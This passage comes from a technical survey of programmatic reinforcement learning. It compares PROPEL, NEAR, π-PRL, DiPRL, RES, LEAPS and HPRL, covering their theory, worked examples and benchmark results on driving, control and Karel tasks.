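$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi_t)\right] - J(\pi^*) = O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T + \epsilon} + \beta\right).$$

The left side is the regret, which measures how much worse these programs perform on average than the best one. On the right, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, and $\beta$ bounds their bias, the error that more rollouts would not average out. The estimates are biased partly because PROPEL computes gradients only for the network, while the theory requires gradients over the whole space of mixed policies. Finally, $\epsilon$ bounds the distance between the program that the search returns and the true nearest program.

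This example assumes $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and ignores the constants hidden by the $O$. If every projection is exact, the bound is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.14 after 100 rounds and still 0.10 after 10,000. Projection errors don't build up from round to round, but running more rounds doesn't remove their effect.

The longer version of the theorem shows the role of the step size. For the squared norm, it bounds the regret by

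$$\frac{D^2}{\eta T} + \frac{\epsilon D}{\eta} + \eta(\sigma^2 + L_J^2) + \beta D,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two programs and $L_J$ limits how quickly the cost can change from one policy to another. A larger step reduces the first two terms, including the one for projection error, and increases the third, which comes mostly from noisy gradients.

The theorem compares PROPEL only with other programs, so the representation gap doesn't appear in it. PROPEL could satisfy the bound perfectly even if every program in the language crashes. In the DAgger guarantee of Ross and colleagues, by contrast, the error term grows if the learner cannot express what the expert does. PROPEL's bound also covers the average over all rounds, while the algorithm returns the program from the last round.

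### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes that the cost is convex over the space of policies, which means that averaging the outputs of two policies gives a policy whose cost is no higher than the average of their two costs. Driving seems to violate this easily. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, a policy that swerves left and a policy that swerves right both have a low cost, but their average drives straight into the obstacle.

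Verma acknowledges in the 2021 dissertation that it may be impossible to check convexity for a given task and language, and that without convexity the guarantees fail in some constructed examples. Verma still believes the assumption usually holds for reasonably expressive languages and the cost functions that most tasks need. The swerving example makes that hard to accept for driving in general, but the assumption may be closer to true on an empty track, near a controller that already works.

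The set of programs must also be convex, meaning that any average of two programs is in the set. The toy language's set is not convex because 1.25, halfway between 1 and 1.5, is not an allowed constant. That is why the search could get stuck at 1, and could settle on 1.5 in the second example even though the cost there was convex. Verma and colleagues point out that allowing policies that choose randomly among programs makes the set convex. But PROPEL returns a single program, and a random mixture of many would be harder to read.

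Finally, $\epsilon$ has to be bounded. Verma and colleagues derive a bound for DAgger with a convex imitation loss, but it has the same limitation as DAgger's own guarantee, because a program search may miss the best fit to the data.

Another bound covers the weight $\lambda$ on the network. It has the form $O(\lambda\sigma\sqrt{1/T + \epsilon} + \lambda^2 L^2)$, where $L$ describes how sharply the cost curves. As written, it falls to zero as $\lambda$ does, even though with $\lambda = 0$ the network has no effect and the program never improves. This happens because the proof uses a larger step size when $\lambda$ is smaller, which inflates a term hidden in the $O$. The formula therefore gives a reason to keep the correction modest, but it can't be used to choose $\lambda$. Similarly, the theory as a whole identifies the errors that matter but doesn't establish that PROPEL will find a good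 racing program.

### Lap times and crashes

Verma and colleagues tested two versions of PROPEL in TORCS, one using PID programs like those of NDPS and the other using regression trees, which are decision trees that end in fixed actions instead of controllers. The corresponding methods that keep the network fixed are NDPS for the programs and VIPER for the trees.

Each entry below is the median, over 25 seeds, of the best lap time in seconds in a three-lap race, followed by the share of seeds that crashed. A crash counts as an infinite lap time, so a dash means more than half the seeds crashed.

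| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| NDPS | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
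| PROPEL, PID programs | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

PROPEL beat NDPS, its fixed-network counterpart, on every track. Its PID programs had median laps 6 to 13 percent faster than those of NDPS on the first three tracks, and they crashed far less often. On Alpine 2, 4 of PROPEL's 25 programs crashed, compared with 23 of the 25 from NDPS.

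Some of the apparent gain in speed comes from avoiding crashes. On Aalborg, only 15 of the 25 NDPS programs finished a lap, so the median, the 13th fastest, is close to the slowest of those that finished. PROPEL had 22 programs finish, so its median is near the middle of the finishers.

PROPEL also left much of the gap to the network. Its PID programs were 19, 33 and 46 percent slower than DDPG on the three tracks where DDPG has a median. Changing the language affected speed more than changing the training method, probably because PROPEL finds better programs within a language but cannot make the language more expressive. VIPER, which copies a fixed network into a tree, was faster than PROPEL with PID programs on all three tracks. PROPEL's trees roughly matched DDPG on G-Track, beat it on E-Road and were 9 percent slower on Aalborg. However, Verma describes the trees as less interpretable,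 worse at generalizing and harder to verify than PID programs.

The first version of the work, *Imitation-Projected Policy Gradient for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* by Verma, Le and colleagues, reported a more favourable result. It gave one lap time for each method on each track, and the trees beat DDPG on all five. On Aalborg, the trees took 99.96 seconds and DDPG took 104.01, but that order reversed with 25 seeds.

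One of PROPEL's published programs has the same structure as the acceleration program that NDPS found for Aalborg, but different numbers. It is a PID controller on engine speed, with a target of 0.45 when TrackPos is between −0.011 and 0.011 and 0.39 otherwise. The weights are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39 in both cases. That central band is eleven times wider than in the NDPS program but still covers only about 11 centimetres of a ten-metre track. Inside it, the output is roughly 0.22 higher.

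Verma and colleagues also used an SMT solver to prove a smoothness property of this program, which took 0.49 seconds. If the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. This guarantee is weak because the gas pedal only runs from 0 to 1, but it holds for every possible input.

### How much did the hand-written controller contribute?

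PROPEL started these runs from the hand-written PID controller in the first row of the table. The controller is very slow, taking more than twice as long as the network to lap Aalborg, but it did not crash on any track. DDPG, NDPS and VIPER did not have this advantage, so their crash rates are not directly comparable with PROPEL's.

To see what happens without it, Verma and colleagues also started PROPEL from networks trained with DDPG. In that case, PROPEL first projects the network onto a program.

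| PROPEL started from a DDPG network | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID programs | 97.76 (12%) | 108.06 (8%) | 140.48 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| Trees | 78.47 (16%) | 85.46 (4%) | – (56%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |

On the two hardest tracks, the crash rates are again identical to DDPG's. PROPEL's success there depended on its hand-written starting policy. Alternating between network and program didn't make up for starting with a network that couldn't finish a lap.

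The alternation still seems to have produced faster programs. When it started from a neural network, its PID programs had median laps 10 to 15 percent quicker than those of the NDPS programs on all three easier tracks. On E-Road and Aalborg, they were also quicker than the programs PROPEL found when it started from the hand-written controller. They crashed less often than the NDPS programs on G-Track and E-Road, but slightly more often on Aalborg, where 12 crashed compared with 10 for NDPS.

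A fairer test of whether programs are more reliable than networks would give a network the same controller to start from. Verma describes such experiments in TORCS, using a mixed policy that averages a network and a fixed controller and never projects the result back to a program. The most successful version adjusts the weighting during training so that the controller counts for more when the network is uncertain. It drove faster than both the controller and DDPG, and its results varied less between runs than DDPG's. A network can also benefit from a safe starting point, so PROPEL's low crash rates aren't good evidence that programs are inherently safer.

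Two smaller tasks provide better evidence for training the network and the program together, because DDPG learns both tasks reliably. One is a version of MountainCar with continuous actions. The other is Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum up and keeps it upright. Scores are averages over 25 seeds, and higher is better.

| Method | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.59 | −875.53 |
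| DDPG network | 97.16 | −132.70 |
| NDPS | 66.98 | −435.71 |
| VIPER | 64.86 | −394.11 |
| PROPEL, PID programs | 95.63 | −187.71 |
| PROPEL, trees | 96.56 | −139.09 |

On MountainCar and Pendulum, the network is good and the hand-written controller is nearly useless, so neither a failed oracle nor a strong starting program can explain the difference between NDPS and PROPEL. PROPEL's PID programs closed about 95 percent of the gap between NDPS and the network on MountainCar, and about 82 percent on Pendulum. The language could evidently express much better policies than NDPS found by imitating a finished network. PROPEL runs a new program search in every round, so some of its advantage may come from the extra search. Even so, these results are the strongest support for PROPEL's central idea.

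### Later responses

PROPEL does not specify how to train the network, how to search for the program or which language to use. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) focuses on the program search. Its method scores programs against recorded actions, which needs no further rollouts, so it searches much more widely for each projection. The paper reports a simple, effective program for the pendulum task. This result supports the projection step but not the full alternation, because the program imitates a network that had already learned the task.

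Qiu and Zhu reject imitation altogether. They group PROPEL with methods that need a pretrained oracle, and argue that such methods find suboptimal programs because they list possible structures greedily under the oracle's guidance. This description fits NDPS better than PROPEL, which trains a new network in every round and can start from a program. But part of the criticism applies to both. In PROPEL, the reward trains only the network and affects the program indirectly, through a search for the program that best imitates the network. Qiu and Zhu instead make the program differentiable, including the choice of its structure, so that policy gradients can train it directly on the reward.

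## Can gradient descent choose the structure of a program?

Gradient descent adjusts numbers by small amounts, but a choice between grammar rules is discrete. A relaxation replaces that choice with something continuous that a gradient method can train. Some researchers fill the unfinished parts of a program with neural networks and use the networks' performance to decide which program to finish. Others keep every grammar option, assign each a probability, and train the probabilities along with the rest of the policy.

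### Neural networks as placeholders

Shah and colleagues developed a method of the first kind, neural admissible relaxation (NEAR). The search starts with an empty program and applies one grammar rule at a time. Each rule has a cost $s$, so longer programs cost more, and a finished program also pays for its prediction error $\zeta$. The goal is the program with the lowest total cost,

$$\min_{\alpha,\theta}\; s(\alpha) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta).$$

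The difficulty is that a half-written program has no prediction error yet. NEAR therefore puts a neural network in each gap, trains the networks together with the program's own parameters, and takes the resulting error as an estimate $h(u)$ of the cost still to come for the partial program $u$. Adding the cost $g(u)$ of the rules used so far gives the priority

$$f(u) = g(u) + h(u).$$

The A\* algorithm, a standard form of best-first search, always works next on the partial program with the lowest priority value.

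Suppose one partial program branches on a condition and has $g = 0.20$ and $h = 0.05$, while another is a plain sum with $g = 0.10$ and $h = 0.30$. The search expands the branching program because its $g + h$ is 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the sum. If it then completes the branching program at a total cost of 0.32, it can stop without trying any completion of the sum, provided 0.40 is a lower bound on the cost of those completions.

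An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost $J(u)$, which is the extra rule cost plus the error of the best completion. NEAR's estimate $h(u)$ is admissible when the networks can imitate every possible completion closely enough, training finds their best weights, and no rule has a negative cost. Because networks have limited size and training can get stuck, Shah and colleagues allow an error $\epsilon$ and require only that $h(u) \le J(u) + \epsilon$. A\* then returns a program whose total cost is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Until the search ends, some partial program $u$ that leads to the best program is still waiting to be expanded. Its priority is at most $g(u) + J(u) + \epsilon$, where $g(u)$ is the rule cost so far, so the search would choose $u$ before accepting a program with a total cost above that bound.

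However, nobody measures $\epsilon$ in a real search, and a network that trains badly can make the search overlook a good branch. If very capable networks fit the data almost perfectly in any gap, $h$ is close to zero everywhere, and the search can do little more than try short programs first.

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on sequence classification, using programs to label what two mice or two fruit flies were doing, or which basketball player had the ball, in recorded behaviour. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over three trials. F1 combines the fraction of a program's detections that are correct with the fraction of real cases it detects. The second version of NEAR uses the same estimate in a depth-first search that discards any partial program whose priority value exceeds the cost of the best finished program.

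| Task | Best of four other searches | NEAR with A\* | NEAR with depth-first search | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, sniffing | 0.338 | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| Mice, no behaviour of interest | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Flies, seven actions | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Basketball, ball handler | 0.857 | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.950 |

The other searches were enumeration, random sampling, Monte Carlo tree search and a genetic algorithm. NEAR did clearly better than these on three of the four tasks and about the same on the fourth, where programs of depth one to three were enough.

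Shah and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. Each estimate requires training a network, which is practical when every network can reuse the same recordings. If rewards replaced labels, each partial program would need its own reinforcement learning run, and Qiu and Zhu point out that one run may take millions of environment steps. The data would also shift as the policy changed. *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders* (2021) applied NEAR to a problem whose labels change during training, and found that each change invalidated the estimates from earlier iterations. A search could avoid both problems by imitating a fixed set of actions from an oracle, but it would then depend on having an oracle.

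### Keeping every program at once

Cui and Zhu (2021), in *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures*, proposed dPads, which learns a probability distribution over all the derivations a grammar allows and prunes the unlikely ones. They also tested it on sequence classification. Qiu and Zhu brought the idea to reinforcement learning with a method they call π-PRL. Its grammar is small:

```
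E ::= C | if B then C else E
B ::= weighted sum of observations >= 0
```

`C` is a controller that outputs an action. To make the whole language differentiable, π-PRL has to relax both the conditions inside a program and the choice of rules used to build it.

For a condition, π-PRL uses the same kind of blend as Shah and colleagues. If $\phi(s)$ is the weighted sum in state $s$ and the gate is the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the relaxed if-statement is

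$$\pi_{\text{if}}(a\mid s) = \sigma(\phi(s))\,\pi_1(a\mid s) + \big(1-\sigma(\phi(s))\big)\,\pi_2(a\mid s).$$

In a longer program the gates multiply. With two conditions in a row, the last controller has weight $(1-\sigma(\phi_1))(1-\sigma(\phi_2))$.

For the structure, each `E` could become either a controller or another if-statement. π-PRL gives each option $i$ a trainable number $w_i$ and turns these numbers into expansion probabilities with a softmax, $e^{w_i}/\sum_j e^{w_j}$. Unlike the gates, these probabilities are the same in every state. A program path $\zeta$ is a complete series of such choices, and its probability $P(\zeta)$ is the product of the expansion probabilities along it. The relaxed policy is the weighted sum over all of them,

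$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\,\pi_\zeta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\zeta$ is the program built by path $\zeta$, with gates in place of hard conditions. This is the form Hu and colleagues use. For continuous actions, Qiu and Zhu instead blend the controllers' outputs and use the result as the mean of a normal distribution.

For example, a relaxed policy for CartPole might mix two candidate programs. The first has probability 0.3, has no condition, and pushes left half the time. The second has probability 0.7 and pushes left 90 percent of the time if $\phi > 0$ and 10 percent of the time otherwise. In a state where $\phi = 1$, the gate is 0.731, so the second program pushes left with probability 0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.1 = 0.685. The relaxed policy then pushes left with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.685, or about 0.63.

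### Why this needs no oracle

Neurally directed program search needed an oracle because the return provided no gradient for moving from one program to another. The relaxed policy's action probabilities, by contrast, change smoothly with every gate and expansion weight, so an ordinary policy gradient method can train them all from the reward.

For a single softmax choice between programs, the effect on the structure is easy to calculate. Differentiating the weighted sum gives

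$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial w_i} = P_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

If action $a$ turns out better than expected, training moves $w_i$ in the direction of this derivative, so a program gains weight if it gave that action more probability than the mixture did. In the CartPole example, after a successful push to the left, the derivative is 0.7 × (0.685/0.629 − 1), or about +0.062, for the branching program and about −0.062 for the unconditional program. Training thus shifts weight from one structure to the other without running the two programs separately.

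π-PRL alternates between two updates. It improves the parameters inside the programs while holding the expansion weights fixed, then improves the expansion weights while holding the parameters fixed. After training, it keeps the most likely option at each choice, which leaves one program, and trains that program's parameters further.

Qiu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated robot tasks, using ten random seeds. In two tasks a four-legged "Ant" walks to a goal, in a third a two-legged "HalfCheetah" jumps hurdles, and in the last an arm pushes an object. Each score is the final distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance.

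| Task | π-PRL with trained skills | π-PRL with weighted sums only | Neural policy using the same skills | Program imitating that neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Pusher | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Direct training beat imitation by a wide margin, but each controller in these programs blended several neural networks that Qiu and Zhu had trained beforehand to perform basic skills, such as walking up, down, left or right. When the controllers were plain weighted sums of the observations instead, the Ant ended up almost as far from its goal as it started. So π-PRL needs no expert in the task itself, but here it depended on networks already trained to walk.

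### What is lost when only one program remains

Cutting the tree down to one program deletes every program path but the most likely one and replaces the gates with hard conditions. In the CartPole example, the branching program remains. Because $\phi$ is positive, that program pushes left with probability 0.9, whereas the policy that training optimized pushed left with probability 0.63.

Hu and colleagues analyse the deletion. Let $m$ be the total probability of the deleted paths, $Q_{\text{del}}(s)$ the average value of following them in state $s$, and $Q_{\text{keep}}(s)$ the same for the path that remains. If $\pi$ is the relaxed policy and $\tilde\pi$ the one left after deletion, the change in expected return is

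$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[m\,(Q_{\text{keep}}(s) - Q_{\text{del}}(s))\big],$$

averaged over the states that the remaining program visits. The loss is large when the deleted paths had a lot of probability and did something useful that the remaining one doesn't.

On Ant RandomGoal, π-PRL performed about as well as DiPRL, the method Hu and colleagues propose, for the first half of training. π-PRL then cut its tree, and its performance fell and did not recover in the second half. Qiu and Zhu, however, had reported that further training restored their programs to the level of the tree on all four robot tasks. A shorter training budget could explain the difference on the maze, where Qiu and Zhu's runs took about 8 million steps in total and Hu and colleagues allowed 5 million, but not on Ant RandomGoal, where Hu and colleagues allowed 6 million steps to Qiu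 and Zhu's 3.5 million.

### Entropy and the bound on deleted probability

DiPRL keeps the relaxed tree but pushes it towards a single program while it trains. The measure of how undecided the tree remains is its architecture entropy,

$$H = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta),$$

which is zero when one path has all the probability and largest when all paths are equally likely. Training maximizes the return subject to $H \le \bar H$, where $\bar H$ is a small target.

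Low entropy limits how much a cut can delete. Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the most likely path. No path has a higher probability, so $-\ln P(\zeta) \ge -\ln p_{\max}$ for every $\zeta$. The entropy is the average of the left-hand side, so it can't be smaller than the right-hand side either. Hence $H \ge -\ln p_{\max}$, which rearranges to $p_{\max} \ge e^{-H}$, and the deleted probability satisfies

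$$m = 1 - p_{\max} \le 1 - e^{-H}.$$

| Path probabilities | Entropy $H$ | Bound on deleted probability | Actually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The bound is loose, especially when one path already dominates, but it approaches zero as the entropy does. If the values of the kept and deleted paths never differ by more than $\Delta$, the return changes by at most $\Delta m/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so the guarantee is weak unless $m$ is tiny.

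An entropy target of zero would give the strongest guarantee, but it can force the tree to settle on a poor program before training has explored the others. DiPRL sets the target to a tenth of the maximum entropy, or about 0.18 for programs of depth up to six. It automatically strengthens the penalty when the entropy is above the target and weakens it when the entropy is below. In most experiments, the final entropy was far below the target.

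### How well DiPRL works

Hu and colleagues ran every method with three random seeds and the same training budget per task. They limited programs and trees to depth six. The comparison includes proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that trains a neural network, and VIPER, which uses the PPO network as its oracle. It also includes DTSemNets, which trains a network built to be equivalent to a decision tree. In DoorKey, which differs from the Karel task of the same name, the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal, and it earns more for being quick.

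| Task | PPO | VIPER | DTSemNets | π-PRL after the cut | π-PRL after further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 326.76 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.57 | −67.83 | −78.98 | −86.63 | −89.37 | −79.93 |
| MountainCar | −98.57 | −97.13 | −199.99 | −178.58 | −171.83 | −110.79 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283.11 | 164.33 | 257.61 | 239.90 | 257.21 | 260.21 |

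DiPRL came close to the neural policy on DoorKey, where π-PRL's relaxed tree had scored 0.63 before the cut halved that score. On MountainCar, π-PRL's relaxed tree scored only −172.50 even before the cut, so the cut can't be the main reason for its poor result. π-PRL's final programs there had an average depth of 1.33, compared with 3.67 for DiPRL, which suggests that the two methods produced quite different structures.

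The robot tasks show larger drops. This table gives the final distance to the goal, so lower is better.

| Task | PPO | DTSemNets | π-PRL, relaxed tree | After the cut | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.53 | 10.27 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Pusher2D | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant RandomGoal | 3.80 | 2.23 | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
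| Ant CrossMaze | 6.65 | 8.37 | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

On Ant RandomGoal, the cut raised π-PRL's distance from the goal from 1.84 to 3.05, and further training reversed a little over half of that increase. DiPRL reached 0.99, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 0.83, so the size of its lead is uncertain. DiPRL uses its whole training budget on the relaxed tree, while π-PRL reserves half or more on these tasks for training after the cut, so some of DiPRL's advantage over the relaxed tree may come from longer training. On Ant CrossMaze, the relaxed tree earned more reward than DiPRL, 363 to 220, although it finished farther from the goal.

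The entropy explanation doesn't fit the results on HalfCheetah Hurdle. π-PRL's tree had almost settled on one program, with a final entropy of 0.4 percent of the maximum. The bound implies that the cut deleted less than 1 percent of the probability on average, but the mean reward fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the hard conditions, which the analysis of deleted paths leaves out. DiPRL scored 724 on the same task with programs of the same average depth, 1.67. Its entropy constraint acts only on the structure, so it isn't clear why the constraint would have made the conditions more robust.

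Experiments with the penalty give more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues compared DiPRL's scores before and after the cut at several fixed penalty strengths. On DoorKey, DiPRL scored 0.94 before and 0.70 after with a strength of 0.001, and 0.92 and 0.91 with a strength of 0.5. But it scored only 0.62 and 0.13 with the intermediate strength of 0.01, which shows how much results from three seeds can vary. When the strength was adjusted automatically, it scored 0.95 both before and after.

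### How much structure is there to choose?

π-PRL and DiPRL share a grammar in which an if-statement can contain another only in its else-branch. Every program is therefore a single chain of conditions, and its depth determines its structure. With a maximum depth of six, gradient descent chooses among six structures.

Someone could train all six programs separately. On Ant Cross Maze, Qiu and Zhu needed about 4 million environment steps to train a program from scratch once its structure was known. Six such runs would take around 24 million steps, while π-PRL's search and the training that followed took 8 million. That is a useful reduction, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform with grammars that allow thousands of structures. Qiu and Zhu bound the work of evaluating a relaxed tree by $O((km)^d)$, where $k$ is the number of grammar rules, $m$ here is the largest number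 of nonterminals in a rule, and $d$ is the depth. Computation grows quickly with richer grammars and deeper programs because the tree has to run all of its candidates at every step.

### Reading a program off a neural network

Languages with only if-statements and weighted sums don't require a search over program structures. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train a small neural network with ordinary reinforcement learning and translate it into an exactly equivalent program.

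The translation works because of a common type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one such neuron computes $v\max(0, w\cdot x + b) + c$, and this is already an if-statement:

```
if w*x + b > 0: v*(w*x + b) + c
else:           c
```

Orfanos and Lelis trained a network with one hidden neuron on the continuous version of MountainCar. The resulting program simplifies to "accelerate left if the car is moving left, otherwise accelerate right". It scores 92.2, above the 90 needed to solve the task.

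With more neurons, the program checks each one in turn. Once it has determined which are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In one of the paper's examples, a network has three hidden neurons, and only the third is on for the input (0.5, −0.5). Its value is $x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2$. The output layer multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, so that branch of the program returns $1.2x_1 - 0.12x_2 + 2.84$, which is 3.5, the same as the network's output. The translation is exact because the conditions were hard from the start.

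Orfanos and Lelis use actor-critic training, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good the results will be. Only the actor becomes the program, so the critic can be large. A network with $n$ hidden neurons gives a tree of depth $n$ with up to $2^n$ branches, but training never builds the tree, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to $n$.

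They compared the method, called RES, with earlier ones on eight control tasks. Each score is the average reward over three runs, or five for RES. The last column is for a version that uses 32 neurons and drops every branch the policy did not reach in trial runs.

| Task | VIPER | NDPS | π-PRL | RES, 6 neurons | RES, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
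| Walker2D | 771 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,763 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 |
| BipedalWalker | 193 | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 |

Orfanos and Lelis say that the six-neuron version beats π-PRL on six tasks, but by these averages it wins five, since π-PRL is also ahead on Walker2D. That is still a strong result for a method that doesn't search over programs. The designer has to choose the number of neurons, whereas π-PRL selects the depth itself, but choosing among six depths doesn't seem to have helped much. The 32-neuron programs do better on most tasks but are longer. Even after pruning, they have between about 200 and 5,000 branches, and each condition assigns a weight to every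 sensor reading, so few people could follow them.

None of these policy languages has loops. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL may settle on a worse program when the best strategy needs a loop, and they leave loops to future work. Extending the relaxation to loops is not straightforward. A relaxed tree of if-statements starts from the top at every step, so it can average the actions of all its programs without recording which program proposed which action. A program with a `while` loop has to store its place in the code between steps. After a few steps, a blend of such programs could be at many places in the code at once, and the policy would have to track the probability of each.

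## Is it easier to search a learned space of programs or the programs themselves?

Loops are hard to relax, so gradient descent offers little help with a language like Karel's. Trivedi and colleagues made the search continuous in another way, by training one neural network to turn Karel programs into vectors (lists of numbers) and a second to turn vectors back into programs. A search can then take small steps among the vectors and test the programs they decode to. The method is called Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis (LEAPS), and the set of vectors is its latent space.

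These networks contain no information about the task, unlike the oracle in neurally directed program search. One latent space serves all the Karel tasks, and the search for each task uses only the return. This approach rests on the premise, as stated in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, that a learned space is easier to search than the programs themselves.

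### Turning programs into vectors

Trivedi and colleagues sampled 50,000 different programs from the grammar, without reference to any task. The programs average 17.9 symbols, and the longest has 44. The team used 35,000 of them to train a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder maps a program to a probability distribution over vectors. The decoder is trained to reproduce the original program from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses.

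The reconstruction loss concerns the text of the program $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}^P = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\rho)}\left[\log p(\rho\mid z)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\rho)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid\rho)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(\rho\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder outputs $\rho$ from the vector $z$. The first term is small when the decoder recovers the original program. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the encoder's distributions close to $p(z)$, a fixed bell curve around the origin. A vector drawn from that bell curve is then likely to decode to a sensible program, so the search can start from one.

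Programs with different text can behave identically, so the second loss runs the original and the rebuilt program from the same starting states and rewards the decoder for matching actions:

$$R_{\text{mat}} = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{the first } t \text{ actions are identical}\},$$

where $N$ is the length of the longer run. If the original is `repeat 3: move` and the copy moves twice and then turns left, the reward is 2/3. If the copy is `move; move; move`, the reward is 1. Running a program has no gradient, so Trivedi and colleagues train this part with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method.

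The third loss does have a gradient. An extra network receives the vector and the current state, and learns to predict the action that the original program takes in that state. It can do this well only if the vector contains information about the program's behaviour, so its errors also train the encoder to include that information. LEAPS doesn't need this network after training.

To test the losses, Trivedi and colleagues had the search reproduce the behaviour of four held-out programs, with a top score of 1.1. The average score was 0.67 with the reconstruction loss alone, 0.72 with the reconstruction and second losses, 0.75 with the reconstruction and third losses, and 0.84 with all three. They also measured whether programs with nearby vectors behave alike. On held-out test programs, the matching reward between neighbours was 0.22 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.27 with all three.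 The behaviour losses made the space smoother, but neighbours still began to behave differently early in most runs.

### One iteration of the search

LEAPS searches the vectors with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of vectors from a normal distribution around the current centre.
2. Decode each vector into a program.
3. Run the programs on the task and record their returns.
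4. Take the vectors with the highest returns, called the elite, and move the centre to their average.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and a batch of four contained (1.0, 0.4) with return 0.5, (0.8, 0.6) with return 0.4, (0.2, 0.9) with return 0.1 and (−0.5, 0.1) with return 0. With an elite of two, the new centre is (0.9, 0.5), and the next batch comes from around that point. Averaging helps if the programs between two good ones also tend to be good. If the two elite programs solve the task in different ways, their average may decode to a program that does neither.

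LEAPS did best where a short loop solves the task. On StairClimber it scored 1.00 over five seeds, compared with 0.13 for a neural policy with the same five perceptions. The LEAPS programs for StairClimber and Maze also worked on 100 × 100 grids. But on Harvester LEAPS scored 0.45, while a neural policy that saw the whole grid scored 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues point out that their handwritten solution for Harvester is longer and more complex than most of the training programs.

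### Composing several programs

*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in LEAPS. LEAPS can't produce programs much longer than those in its training set, and it scores each program only by its return for the whole episode. The paper's method, HPRL, builds a long program from several short ones.

HPRL trains a second neural network, the meta-policy, whose actions are vectors in the latent space. The meta-policy takes the grid as input and outputs a vector, which the decoder turns into a program. The program runs until it finishes or has taken 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward that program collected and outputs the next vector based on the current grid. After a fixed number of rounds, HPRL joins the programs end to end. Because each program has its own reward, an ordinary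 policy gradient method such as PPO can train the meta-policy to choose better programs.

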